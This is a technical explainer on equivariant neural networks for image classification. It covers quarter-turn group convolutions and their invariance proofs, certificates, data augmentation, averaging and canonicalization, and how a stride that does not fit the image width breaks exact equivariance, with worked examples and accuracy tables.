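# Rotation-, Reflection- and Scale-Equivariant Networks as Guarantees Against Geometric Transformations

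## What an invariance guarantee promises

An equivariant neural network's design fixes in advance how its output responds when the input is rotated, reflected or resized. The most familiar examples are image classifiers that give the same answer for a picture and a rotated copy of it, whatever the picture shows and whatever the network has learned. They suit images with no natural top or bottom, such as tissue samples, which can lie either way round under a microscope, and galaxies, which a telescope can capture at any angle. An ordinary network trained on many rotated pictures may learn the same behaviour, but the equivariant design comes with a proof of it.

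Convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition, already have one property of this kind. They slide the same small filters across the whole image, so shifting the image also shifts the network's internal maps, apart from effects at the edges. But Cohen and Welling (2016) showed in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* that rotating an image and then filtering it generally gives a different result from filtering it and then rotating. They built a network in which both orders give the same result. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) builds on their general plan of using equivariant layers first and an invariant step at the end.

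### Images, turns and orbits

For a classifier, an image is a grid of numbers. *An Introduction to Equivariant Convolutional Neural Networks for Continuous Groups* (Bekkers, 2021) gives the example of a colour image of 28 by 28 pixels, which assigns three numbers (red, green and blue) to each of 784 positions. The classifier is a function f that maps the grid to a list of scores, one for each class. It labels the image with the class that has the highest score.

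A group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo without leaving the set. For example, the rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. Rotating by 90 degrees and then by 180 is the same as rotating by 270, and rotating by 270 undoes a rotation by 90. The rotation by 0 degrees is the transformation that does nothing, which every group must include.

A group action assigns to each member g of the group an operation T_g on images, such that applying two operations in turn equals applying their combination once: T_g(T_h x) = T_gh x. For example, one counterclockwise quarter turn of an image with the rows *ab* and *cd* gives the rows *bd* and *ac*. A second gives *dc* and *ba*, a third *ca* and *db*, and the fourth brings back *ab* and *cd*. Each turn moves the values without changing them, so two quarter turns give exactly the same grid as one half turn. Rotations by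 other angles can fail this requirement when software has to interpolate new pixel values.

The orbit of an image is the set of images that the group's transformations can produce from it. Under quarter turns, most images have an orbit of four. An image that a half turn leaves unchanged has an orbit of two, or of one if a quarter turn also leaves it unchanged, as with a uniform grey square. Two orbits are either identical or share no images, so every image belongs to exactly one orbit.

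### From equivariance to invariance

A function f is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in a known way:

f(Tx) = T'f(x), for every image x and every transformation T in the group.

Cohen and Welling stress that T and T' need not be the same. T moves pixels, while T' acts on the output of f, which may be a stack of internal maps whose order also changes. A network that outlines a tumour should be equivariant, because the outline should turn with the scan. Invariance is the special case in which T' does nothing, so f(Tx) = f(x). A classifier with this property gives every image in an orbit the same scores, and so the same label.

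The usual way to obtain invariance is to chain equivariant layers and finish with an invariant step. Let B₁ and B₂ be equivariant layers and A the invariant step, and let each part accept the transformation that the part before it hands on. Then

A(B₂(B₁(Tx))) = A(B₂(T'B₁(x))) = A(T''B₂(B₁(x))) = A(B₂(B₁(x))).

Each layer passes the transformation on to the next, and the final step removes it, however many layers there are. The argument doesn't depend on the learned weights, so the equation holds before, during and after training, for photographs and random static alike. It is exact except for rounding. Computers store numbers with finitely many digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result.

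A could be group pooling, which takes the maximum or average over all the values from the last equivariant layer. Suppose this layer returns four maps, one for each orientation, and a quarter turn of the input reorders the maps and turns each of them. The maximum or average stays the same because it does not depend on the order of the values. The layers that produce such maps use a group convolution, which applies one filter in every orientation of the group.

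A network that discards orientation early, rather than at the last step, can no longer tell whether features are in the right arrangement. Cohen and Welling raise this objection to using invariance throughout. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) gives a sharper version for linear functions. A linear score that is unchanged by quarter turns can depend only on the average of an image's four turned copies, and one that is unchanged by shifts can depend only on the image's average colour. Equivariant layers with nonlinear steps between them do not have this limit.

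A cruder method, which needs no special layers, is to run any network on all four turned copies of the input and average the four lists of scores. Applying one of the four turns to the input only reorders the copies, so the average does not change. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) study this method, called feature averaging, in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*. The invariance is exact whenever the average can be computed exactly. Four turns require four runs of the network, but for a continuous range of angles, a sample of angles can only approximate the average.

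### Constant, correct and robust

A proof of invariance establishes that the label does not change within an orbit, but not that the label is correct or that it will stay the same under other disturbances.

Invariance does not guarantee correct predictions. A classifier that answers "cat" to every image is invariant to every transformation and nearly always wrong. If an invariant network mistakes a particular tumour for healthy tissue, it will make the same mistake at all four orientations.

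Sometimes the invariance itself causes the error. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives a lower bound on that error. An invariant classifier must give every input in an orbit the same label, so the best it can do is choose the most probable label there and get the rest wrong. In the paper's small example, one orbit holds two inputs with different true labels, which occur with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4. The classifier's error rate is therefore at least 30 percent, and no amount of training or extra data will lower that bound. The paper also sorts handwritten digits by what rotation does to them. A half turn leaves a 0 unchanged, makes a 6 into a 9, and turns a 4 into a shape that the data do not contain. Choosing a group therefore means assuming that its transformations preserve the correct labels, and the mathematics of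 the network cannot check that assumption. Reflection is harmless for tissue slides, for example, but can change the meaning of a road sign.

The third claim concerns disturbances outside the group, such as noise. Adding noise generally moves an image into a different orbit, and invariance does not constrain how the labels of different orbits relate. Invariance can even make a classifier less robust to these disturbances. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two classes of one image each, a white dot and a black dot on a grey background. A linear classifier can separate the two images with a gap of 2. If it must also give the same label to every shifted copy, it can use only the overall brightness, and the gap falls to 2/√d, where d is the number of pixels. At 28 by 28 pixels, that is about 0.07. In the paper's experiments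 on MNIST, which contains small images of handwritten digits, and FashionMNIST, its counterpart for clothing, shift-invariant networks misclassified images after smaller deliberate perturbations than fully connected networks did.

Later evidence for other groups suggests the opposite. In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) added rotation- and scale-equivariant layers to convolutional networks and measured higher accuracy under two standard attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs. They attribute the remaining weakness to perturbations that leave the orbit. The two results do not flatly contradict each other, because they concern different symmetries and baselines. Invariance seems to help against noise in some cases and hurt in others, so anyone who needs robustness to noise has to establish it separately.

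### Certificates and margins

One way to establish invariance is a certificate, which is a proof, or a statistical statement with a known failure rate, that an image's label stays the same over a stated set of transformations. For noise, the set is usually a ball, meaning all images within some distance R of the original. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) warns that the theorem assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding may make the R that a program reports slightly too large.

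Many certificates start from the margin, the gap between the two highest class scores. If those scores are 7.1 and 4.3, the margin is 2.8. If the transformations can move each class score by at most e, the highest score can fall by at most e and any other can rise by at most e. The label therefore cannot change if the margin exceeds 2e, which in this example means e is below 1.4. For noise, if the highest score's lead over each other score can shrink by at most L per unit of distance, no disturbance smaller than the margin divided by L can change the label. A large margin guarantees nothing without a bound on e or L, and finding that bound is the hard part. Wang, Uddin and colleagues work with CLEVER, a method that estimates L from data, so the radius computed from that L is also an estimate.

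Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network both classifies correctly and certifies. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) reports an approximate version at each radius because its guarantees hold with high probability, not with certainty. Certified accuracy can be low because the network misclassifies many images or because it certifies few of them. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) separates these causes for networks that predict an angle. At its largest radius, a quarter of a pixel, the new method certified only 5 percent of the data, but those predictions were off by less than two degrees on average.

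Besides ordinary and certified accuracy, researchers often report accuracy under attack, the share of images on which a particular attack failed. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports all three. Accuracy under attack cannot be lower than certified accuracy, since no attack can succeed where a sound proof exists. The true robustness lies between the two, because a stronger attack might succeed where this one failed.

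### Every input, or one image at a time

An invariant architecture's guarantee covers every possible input and is in place before training begins. Each image is therefore certified over its own orbit without extra computation, so certified accuracy under quarter turns equals ordinary accuracy on the test set. A certificate for an ordinary network covers only one image and one trained network, and it requires a computation that may fail.

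Invariance to quarter turns is easy to check for a single image by running the network on all four orientations and seeing whether the labels agree. If they do, this proves invariance for that image but not for any other. A range of angles contains infinitely many rotations, so no finite set of test runs can cover them all.

One advantage of the per-image promise is that a certificate can cover rotations of up to 10 degrees either way and leave larger ones open. Exact invariance for every input cannot be limited in this way. Suppose a network is exactly invariant, for every input, to rotations of up to 10 degrees, and those rotations combine perfectly. Rotating an image by 10 degrees leaves its label unchanged. The rotated image is also an input, so another 10 degrees leaves the label unchanged too, and after eighteen steps the image is upside down with the same label. *Geometric Deep Learning*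 makes the same point about small deformations in general. They add up to large ones, so they do not form a group, and exact invariance cannot be limited to them.

### Why data augmentation gives neither promise

The common alternative is data augmentation, which trains an ordinary network on rotated copies of the training images as well as the originals, with the same labels. It often works well. *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Ronchetti et al., 2023) found that networks trained this way classified rotated images nearly as well as upright ones, and that specialised designs brought no significant gain in accuracy. This is a good argument for augmentation if only average accuracy matters.

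Augmentation does not guarantee invariance, though. As Lyle and colleagues explain, it minimises a loss averaged over the rotated copies, and a low average does not force the outputs within each orbit to be equal. Even if they were equal for every training image, they could still differ for other images. For linear models with a strictly convex loss (one with a single lowest point), the best solution is invariant, but deep networks meet neither condition.

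Lyle and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits rotated by multiples of 90 degrees and measured how much the outputs varied across rotated copies of the same image. The variation was low on new digits, but on FashionMNIST images it rose during training, even as it fell on the digits. The networks had learned something about rotated digits, but they had not learned to ignore rotation in general.

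Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, found a similar failure much closer to the training data. They trained networks on nine digits in eight orientations each, and on the tenth digit in all of those orientations except upright. Three common architectures did considerably worse on the missing upright digit than on ordinary test images, and training for more than a thousand passes through the data did not help. Sampling more angles did help, because it made the gap between the missing pose and the nearest familiar one small. This test is harder than full augmentation, which would have included the missing pose, but the result suggests that the networks were interpolating between neighbouring examples and had not learned the symmetry as a general rule.

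Nordenfors and Flinth (2025), in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, proved that under idealised training on augmented data, a network with a suitable architecture stays exactly equivariant if its initial weights are exactly equivariant. This equivariance may be unstable, however. In an experiment with quarter turns on MNIST, they perturbed the weights slightly and trained on augmented data with an added penalty for moving away from equivariance. The networks stayed close to equivariance when the penalty was strong but drifted away when it was very weak. Perin and Deny cite proofs that the average over many networks trained on perfectly augmented data does become equivariant, even away from the training data, but this result does not extend to the single network that most people deploy.

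Training with augmentation doesn't guarantee invariance for all inputs, nor does it compute a guarantee for a particular image. *Training or Architecture?* (2021) states that such training schemes "can never yield provable invariance". One can still certify an augmented network afterwards, image by image, and the training may well make more of those attempts succeed, but the proof then comes from the certification.

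An architectural proof covers only the transformation T, on the grid and with the group action that the proof assumes. A deployed classifier receives images altered by a scanner, a camera mount or an image library, and these alterations may differ from T. Before relying on the guarantee, one has to check whether they match.

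## Quarter turns and mirror images on a square pixel grid

When software rotates a square image by a quarter turn, it performs exactly the transformation used in the proof. Cohen and Welling built networks for two groups of such transformations. p4 contains all whole-pixel shifts, all quarter turns and their combinations, and p4m adds reflections.

### Why a quarter turn loses nothing

If the pixel centres have whole-number coordinates, a counterclockwise quarter turn about the origin sends the point (u, v) to (−v, u), which also has whole-number coordinates. Every pixel therefore lands on a pixel position, and no two land on the same one. In an image of n by n pixels, the turned image has in row i and column j the value that the original had in row j and column n + 1 − i, so software never has to interpolate a value or fill an empty corner. This also works when n is even and the centre of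 the image falls between pixels, because a turn about that centre equals a turn about a pixel followed by a whole-pixel shift. Mirror images don't need interpolation or filling either, since they only reverse the order of the pixels in each row.

Apart from shifts, only eight rotations and reflections map the grid onto itself. If one pixel stays in place, its right-hand neighbour must land on one of the four adjacent positions. The neighbour above must stay at a right angle to it, which leaves two choices. The resulting 4 × 2 = 8 transformations are four rotations (including the rotation by 0 degrees) and four reflections. A rotation by 45 degrees would put the right-hand neighbour at about (0.71, 0.71) relative to the fixed pixel, where there is no pixel.

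### The two kinds of layer

Write x(p) for the value of image x at pixel p. Transforming the image by g gives (T_g x)(p) = x(g⁻¹p), so the new value at p is the old value from the position that g moves to p. An ordinary convolution places a small filter w at every position, multiplies the overlapping numbers and adds up the products. The first layer of a p4 network also turns the filter:

(x ⋆ w)(g) = Σ_p x(p) w(g⁻¹p).

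The sum runs over all pixels p, and over the colour channels if there are several. Each g combines a position with one of four orientations, so one filter produces four maps. Researchers call this the lifting layer because it turns an image on the plane into a function on the group.

Its output z has a value for each g, so the filters of later layers must have the same form:

(z ⋆ w)(g) = Σ_h z(h) w(g⁻¹h),

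where h runs over the whole group. Such a filter has four slices, one for each orientation map that it reads. Turning the filter means turning every slice and moving it one place along the cycle of four. The layer can therefore detect a horizontal edge next to a vertical one, for example, in any of the four orientations of the pair.

Rotating a filter by quarter turns only rearranges its entries, so a program can prepare the four copies with a lookup table and pass them to a standard convolution routine. This takes about as much computation as an ordinary convolution with four times as many filters, or eight times as many for p4m.

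### The proof

Let u be any transformation in the group, and apply a later layer to the transformed input T_u z:

(T_u z ⋆ w)(g) = Σ_h z(u⁻¹h) w(g⁻¹h).

Now substitute h = uk. As h runs once through the whole group, so does k, and the sum keeps all its terms:

Σ_k z(k) w(g⁻¹uk) = Σ_k z(k) w((u⁻¹g)⁻¹k) = (z ⋆ w)(u⁻¹g).

The last expression is the value of T_u(z ⋆ w) at g, so the layer is equivariant, whatever the values of z and w.

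The proof for the lifting layer substitutes p = uq, where p and q are pixels. This step is valid only if u maps the pixel grid onto itself, so it fails for a 45-degree turn.

The layers between the convolutions must preserve equivariance too. A pointwise nonlinearity, such as replacing negative values with zero, treats each number the same way regardless of its position, so it gives the same result whether it is applied before or after the numbers move. The four orientation maps of one filter must share a bias, which is a constant that the network adds to a map. If one map had a bias of 0.1 and the next 0.5, turning the image would put the same feature into a map with a different constant. For the same reason, batch normalization, which rescales values during training, needs a single scale and offset for all four maps. Sums of equivariant outputs are equivariant, so networks can also use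 shortcut connections that add an earlier layer's output to a later one.

The last step is group pooling, which takes the maximum over the four orientations at each position and produces one map that turns with the image. Taking a second maximum, over all positions, gives a number that does not change when the image turns. The proof also holds for pooling within small neighbourhoods, but strided layers, which skip positions, can make it fail at some image widths.

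### A worked example

In this example, the image has the rows 1 2 0, 0 3 1 and 2 0 1, and the filter has the rows 1 2 and 0 −1. The filter fits into the image at four positions, so each orientation of the filter gives a 2 by 2 map of values. At the top left, the upright filter covers the rows 1 2 and 0 3 and gives 1·1 + 2·2 + 0·0 + 3·(−1) = 2.

A counterclockwise quarter turn changes the image's rows to 0 1 1, 2 3 0 and 1 0 2. The table lists the maps for both images, with a slash between rows.

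| Filter orientation | Filter | Map of the original image | Map of the turned image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 2 / 0 −1 | 2 1 / 6 4 | −1 3 / 8 1 |
| 90° | 2 −1 / 1 0 | 0 7 / −1 5 | 1 4 / 2 6 |
| 180° | −1 0 / 2 1 | 2 5 / 4 −2 | 7 5 / 0 −1 |
| 270° | 0 1 / −1 2 | 8 −1 / 1 3 | 5 −2 / 2 4 |

Each map in the last column is the quarter turn of the map one row up in the previous column (the top row takes its map from the bottom row). For example, 2 1 / 6 4 turns into 1 4 / 2 6 and moves from the 0° row to the 90° row. The largest of the sixteen values is 8 for both images. Average pooling also gives the same result for both images, 3, after negative values are replaced with zero.

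An ordinary convolution, which uses only the upright filter, would give a maximum of 6 for the original image and 8 for the turned one. An ordinary network could in principle become equivariant by learning all four rotated copies of each filter, but nothing in its design would keep the copies identical apart from their rotation.

### Rounding

Computers store small whole numbers exactly, so the example has no rounding error. Real networks do have some, because a convolution adds the same products in a different order after a turn. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, since the format cannot represent 100,000,001. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (2026) shows how this affects transformers, the networks behind language models. Reordering the inputs of the transformers it studies should only reorder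 their outputs. With rounded sums, this is guaranteed in every such network only when the first two inputs are swapped.

In practice the error is tiny. *GC-LIF* (2026) measured about 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ in an untrained spiking network built for quarter turns. Units in a spiking network fire when an accumulated value crosses a threshold, so rounding can make a unit very close to its threshold fire in one orientation and not in another. Still, after training, accuracy on unrotated digits differed from accuracy across all four orientations by at most 0.01 percentage points. In an ordinary classifier, rounding can change the label only if the margin is similarly tiny.

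The gap is larger when someone turns the object instead of the pixel array. Two scans of a tissue slide, taken before and after turning it by hand, differ in noise, focus and alignment, so the second is not an exact quarter turn of the first.

### Accuracy since 2016

Cohen and Welling first tested p4 on rotated MNIST, a set of 62,000 handwritten digits turned by random angles. Their ordinary seven-layer network misclassified 5.03 percent of the test digits. With p4 convolutions and about the same number of parameters, the error fell to 2.28 percent, compared with 3.98 percent for the best earlier method. A version that pooled over orientations after every layer misclassified 3.21 percent, which supports their argument against discarding orientation early.

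On CIFAR-10 photographs, p4m convolutions reduced the error of a 44-layer network from 9.45 to 6.46 percent. When both networks also trained on mirrored and slightly shifted copies, the reduction was smaller, from 5.61 to 4.94 percent. Most objects in these photographs are upright, which shows that the convolutions can help even when a dataset is not fully symmetric. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) soon applied both groups to tissue images.

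Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, tested a quarter-turn-equivariant version of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Trained from scratch on nine datasets, it scored 10.26 percentage points higher on average than the original, with 8.4 million parameters instead of 50.3 million. The advantage was largest on small datasets and shrank by about 9.7 points for each tenfold increase in training images. When both networks were first trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, the equivariant version scored 2.84 points lower. It initially ran at less than half ConvNeXt's speed, but reorganising the computation made the two equally fast.

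The version with the headline gain of 10.26 points does not guarantee invariance, because its final layer can weight each of the four orientations differently. A quarter turn may therefore still change the label. A second version ends in an invariant step and keeps the guarantee. It scored 4.97 points lower, still about 5.3 points above ordinary ConvNeXt. On the scene dataset SUN397, however, it got only 27.7 percent right, against 35.8 percent for ConvNeXt, presumably because up and down carry information in a scene. Augmenting ConvNeXt's training images with quarter-turned copies left it 13 points behind the invariant version on average.

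### Averaging any classifier over the turns

Feature averaging, the method that Lyle and colleagues studied, gives the same exact promise. For a group G with |G| transformations, it replaces the classifier f with

F(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g f(T_g x).

Averaging a network's output over the four quarter turns takes four runs of the network, or eight with mirror images. *Identifying Gems from Roman RAPIDly* (2026) describes a system for checking detections by the Roman space telescope that averages the output of its image encoder in this way. It uses the four quarter turns for simplicity and to avoid interpolation.

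In *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026) measured the gain from averaging predictions over all eight transformations, which takes eight times the compute, on four sets of tissue images. Nine networks pretrained on tissue gained 0.30 percentage points on average, and six general-purpose networks gained 1.28. Averaging corrected 1.6 predictions for every one it made wrong. The researchers also tested a network built to be equivariant to all eight transformations. It gained nothing on average, as expected, because averaging leaves an invariant classifier unchanged.

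Averaging changed about 3 percent of the tissue networks' labels, against 9 percent for the general-purpose networks. The difference came from the tissue networks' larger margins rather than from invariance learned in training. Chen and colleagues found that turning an image moved the internal representations of both kinds of network by similar amounts, but with larger margins, the movement crossed a class boundary less often.

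To save computation, Chen and colleagues suggest averaging only when the network's first prediction is uncertain. On the dataset with the most classes, this kept about 85 percent of the tissue networks' gain while averaging for only 21 percent of the images. But selective averaging gives up the exact guarantee. The first prediction may be confident for an image in one orientation and uncertain for the same image turned, so that only the second is averaged, and the two answers can differ. To keep the guarantee, the decision to average would have to depend on something that is the same in all orientations.

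### Bringing the image to a standard pose

Canonicalization avoids the repeated runs by turning each image to a standard pose and classifying only that copy. Let c(x) be the transformation that leads from the standard pose to x. The classifier undoes it first:

F(x) = f(T_c(x)⁻¹ x).

The guarantee is exact if turning the image by u changes c(x) to u·c(x), because the extra turn then cancels. This condition means that c is equivariant, and *CP²* (2025) can meet it with a small network that estimates the pose.

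For quarter turns, a simple rule that needs no learning is to read each of the four copies row by row and keep the one whose list of numbers comes last in dictionary order. The image in the worked example has the corner values 1, 0, 1 and 2, so the rule keeps the copy that starts with 2, which has the rows 2 0 1, 0 3 2 and 1 1 0. The turned image leads to the same copy. Two copies can tie only if they are identical, and then the choice doesn't matter. The classifier runs only once, and comparing the copies takes almost no computation.

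The weakness is that a small change to the image can change the pose. Suppose the two brightest corners are opposite each other, with brightness values of 200 and 199. Raising the second by 2 makes it the brightest, so the rule turns the image upside down before the classifier receives it. The scores can then jump, which means no finite limit holds on how fast they change. Invariance to quarter turns still holds, but the margin no longer yields a certificate against noise.

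Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, proved that a cleverer rule cannot remove this problem in general. They studied rules that select a set of transformations for each image and average over that set with equal weights. A standard pose uses a set of one transformation, and full averaging uses the whole group. For a finite group, only full averaging keeps every continuous network continuous, provided that the images without self-symmetry form one connected region. Images of at least 2 by 2 pixels meet this condition for quarter turns, because a self-symmetric image must satisfy at least two independent equations between its pixels, which makes such images too sparse to divide the remaining images into separate regions.

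In the proof, a set of turns cannot change gradually, so a continuous rule must select the same set everywhere. The set must also turn with the image, and only the complete set of four satisfies both requirements. Dym and colleagues avoid the jumps by using unequal weights that change smoothly with the input, but this requires more than one run.

Lin and Levie (2025), in *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks*, choose for each class the pose in which the network scores that class highest. This keeps the result continuous. For quarter turns, however, the network must run on all four rotated copies and take the maximum for each class, which takes as much computation as averaging.

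Some methods learn the rule for choosing a pose. The method in *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) runs a small network on every transformed copy of an image to choose a pose, then runs the large classifier once. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) uses what large pretrained models have learned about natural images. A learned rule can choose the same pose for every transformed copy and still choose one that the classifier handles badly. In *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models* (2023), a rule that chose among eight rotations left only 23 percent of CIFAR-10 images in their original orientation after training. Adding a penalty for rotating images raised this to 76 percent.

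### How many transformations an average needs

Averaging over only some of the transformations would also save computation, but it cannot give exact invariance in general. Tahmasebi and Weber proved this in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (December 2025) for weighted averages whose weights add up to 1 and don't depend on the input. If the possible score functions are varied enough, an exactly invariant average of this kind needs all |G| transformations.

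The four quarter turns show why. If an image's four copies all differ, and a score is 1 for one copy and 0 for the other three, then the weighted averages at the four copies are the four weights in some order. An invariant average must be equal at all four copies, so every weight must be ¼. In the theorem, products of a limited number of simpler score functions are "varied enough" as long as each transformation other than the identity changes at least one score. The theorem does not apply to canonicalization, which chooses a different transformation for each input, or to equivariant layers, which change the network itself.

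Approximate invariance can take far less computation than exact invariance. Tahmasebi and Weber showed that averaging over a number of random transformations proportional to log|G|/ε is enough to shrink the average squared difference between the scores of an image and its transformed copies to a fraction ε of its original size. With their constant of at most 8/3 and ε = 0.1, a group of a million transformations needs about 370. For the four quarter turns, the same formula gives 37, so averaging over all four takes less computation and is exact. The reduction matters for large groups. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Test-Time Symmetrization*, extended the result to language models answering questions about graphs, where a graph with 20 nodes has about 2 × 10¹⁸ equivalent labellings.

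The approximate bound limits an average over many inputs, so a particular image's scores may still change enough to alter its label. Certifying that image would require either a bound on its own scores or the full average.

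## How one pixel of image width breaks the guarantee

The proof for quarter turns assumes that each layer computes a value at every position of the grid. But most image classifiers have layers that skip positions. Skipping shrinks the internal maps, which saves computation and lets later filters cover a larger part of the image. It can also break the equivariance of the whole network, and changing the image width by one pixel can make the difference. In *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023) derived the condition for preserving equivariance and measured how accuracy changes when a network doesn't meet it.

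### Windows that start in a corner

A pooling layer replaces each small window of a map with one number, such as its maximum. The kernel size k is the width of the window, and the stride s is the distance from one window to the next. Software places the first window in the top left corner and adds more as long as complete windows fit. Any pixels left over at the right and bottom edges go unused.

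Suppose a 5 by 5 pixel image has the values 0 to 24, in order row by row, and a layer takes the maximum over 2 by 2 pixel windows with a stride of 2. Four windows fit, and their maxima form the rows 6 8 and 16 18. No window covers the rightmost column or the bottom row, so those pixels don't affect the output.

After a clockwise quarter turn, the image's first two rows are 20 15 10 5 0 and 21 16 11 6 1. The same layer now gives 21 11 and 23 13. An equivariant layer would have given the first result turned clockwise, which is 16 6 and 18 8, so all four values are wrong. This time the layer skips the original's top row and uses its bottom row. Taking a final maximum over all positions does not fix this, since the maximum is 18 for the original image and 23 for the turned one.

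### The stride condition

To derive the condition, it is enough to follow one row of i pixels, numbered from 0 to i − 1. Window number x covers the pixels from sx to sx + k − 1. A quarter turn swaps rows and columns and reverses the order along one of them. The reversal sends pixel j to i − 1 − j, so the window moves to the pixels from i − k − sx to i − 1 − sx. The layer has a window there only if the first of these pixels is a multiple of s. Since sx is already a multiple of s, i − k must be one too:

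(i − k) mod s = 0,

where "mod s" means the remainder after division by s. In the example, (5 − 2) mod 2 = 1, so the layer fails. It would pass at a width of 4 or 6. With a stride of 2, the width and the kernel size must be both even or both odd.

Every layer in the network must meet the condition, for both height and width if the image is rectangular. The same condition applies to reflections, except the one across the diagonal through the top left corner, which leaves the starting corner in place. If a layer first pads the map with p pixels on every side, i becomes i + 2p in the condition.

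*Deep Rotation Equivariant Network* (2017) had already stated an equivalent condition in a short paragraph and called the proof trivial. The condition was still easy to overlook. To simplify the mathematics, Cohen and Welling treated the internal maps as infinite grids, which have no corner to start from. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* counted pooling among the equivariant operations, "allowing layers to be freely stacked", but on a finite array pooling is equivariant only at suitable widths. *Attentive Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2020) reported that its own CIFAR-10 networks were only approximately equivariant for this reason.

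Meeting the condition does not restore equivariance to all of p4, because p4 also includes every whole-pixel shift. *Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks* (2021) explains that a convolution with stride s is equivariant only to shifts by multiples of s. A network that meets the condition gives an image and its quarter turn the same label, but may give a different label to a copy shifted by one pixel.

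### Width 32 and width 33

Edixhoven and colleagues tested the condition by training a network to distinguish a single image from a copy of it rotated by 90 degrees, which an invariant network cannot do. The network had one p4 convolution with a kernel size of 3, a stride of 2 and one pixel of padding, followed by an average over all positions, a maximum over the four orientations and a final layer with two outputs.

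The network separated an image from its turned copy perfectly when the image was 32 pixels wide, but the same architecture could not separate them at all when the width was 33. At width 32, the windows are centred on the even-numbered pixels from 0 to 30. Reversing the row moves these centres to the odd-numbered pixels, so the layer samples the image and its turned copy at entirely different pixels. At width 33, the centres run from 0 to 32, and reversing the row gives the same set.

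The task was artificial, so the result shows only that such a network can react to orientation. To find out whether ordinary training makes it do so, Edixhoven and colleagues trained a p4 version of ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet at the usual width of 224 pixels, which fails the condition. They tracked the equivariance error, the difference between f(Tx) and T'f(x), at five depths over the 90 passes through the data. The error fell early at every depth. After the first cut in the learning rate, at pass 30, it fell further in most of the network but rose rapidly in the last stage, where it settled above its value before training.

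ImageNet photographs are mostly upright, so orientation carries information that a network can use. PatchCamelyon consists of tissue images with no natural orientation, but the error in the last stage rose during training there too, according to the paper's conclusions and its plot of the error. One sentence in the paper describes a gradual decrease instead, which seems to be a mistake. According to Edixhoven's 2023 thesis of the same title, the rise on PatchCamelyon did not coincide with better test accuracy. The network may have learned accidental regularities in the training images. Part of any rise could also come from larger values in the maps, because the error measure is not divided by their size.

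In *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite trend when they trained an approximately equivariant network to find objects in aerial photographs and draw a tilted box around each. The network's equivariance error fell gradually during training. They conclude that aerial detection benefits more from equivariance than classification does. Arbitrary orientation can't fully explain the difference, because PatchCamelyon images have it too. But a detector must also report each object's angle, and feature maps that turn with the image may help with that.

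### What exactness does to accuracy

Edixhoven and colleagues then compared exact p4 networks, approximate ones and ordinary convolutional networks on five datasets. They made a p4 network exact or approximate by changing only the input size. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly. "Rotated" is the average accuracy over all four orientations of the test set, and "upright" is the accuracy on the unrotated test set.

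| Dataset | Exact, rotated and upright | Approximate, rotated | Approximate, upright | Ordinary, rotated | Ordinary, upright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.4 | 79.2 | 94.8 | 52.7 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.3 | 58.8 | 75.0 | 38.6 | 70.1 |
| ImageNet | 72.6 | 60.0 | 72.5 | 48.1 | 70.0 |
| Flowers102 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 86.3 | 68.8 | 82.2 |
| PatchCamelyon | 87.4 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 82.4 | 85.4 |

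The exact networks need only one column because their accuracy is the same in every orientation. The averages for the other networks understate their losses because they include the upright images. On the three turned versions alone, the approximate CIFAR-10 network averages about 74 percent, 21 points below its upright score, and the approximate ImageNet network averages about 56 percent. Approximate equivariance is still far better than none, as the ordinary CIFAR-10 network averages only about 39 percent on the turned versions.

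On upright images, the approximate networks beat the exact ones by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on CIFAR-100, most likely because they use orientation as evidence. Results on handwritten digits support this explanation. A p4 network for MNIST that is exact at width 28 scored 97.7 percent on upright digits, averaged over 100 training runs, against 98.5 percent at width 27 and 98.4 at width 29. Since both neighbouring widths did better, image size alone does not explain the gap. When trained and tested on randomly rotated digits, where orientation does not help identify the class, the network scored 96.9 percent at all three widths.

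Edixhoven's thesis also reports results for the digits 6 and 9 separately. Turning the test images upside down reduced the approximate network's accuracy on both digits to zero. The exact network kept its accuracy of 99 percent on sixes and 95 percent on nines, so it must have relied on differences in how people write the two digits.

The gain on upright images is absent on ImageNet, and on Flowers102 and PatchCamelyon the differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. Both kinds of p4 network beat the ordinary network on upright images in all five datasets, but they use more computation as well as being equivariant, and Edixhoven and colleagues suggest that the extra computation may contribute.

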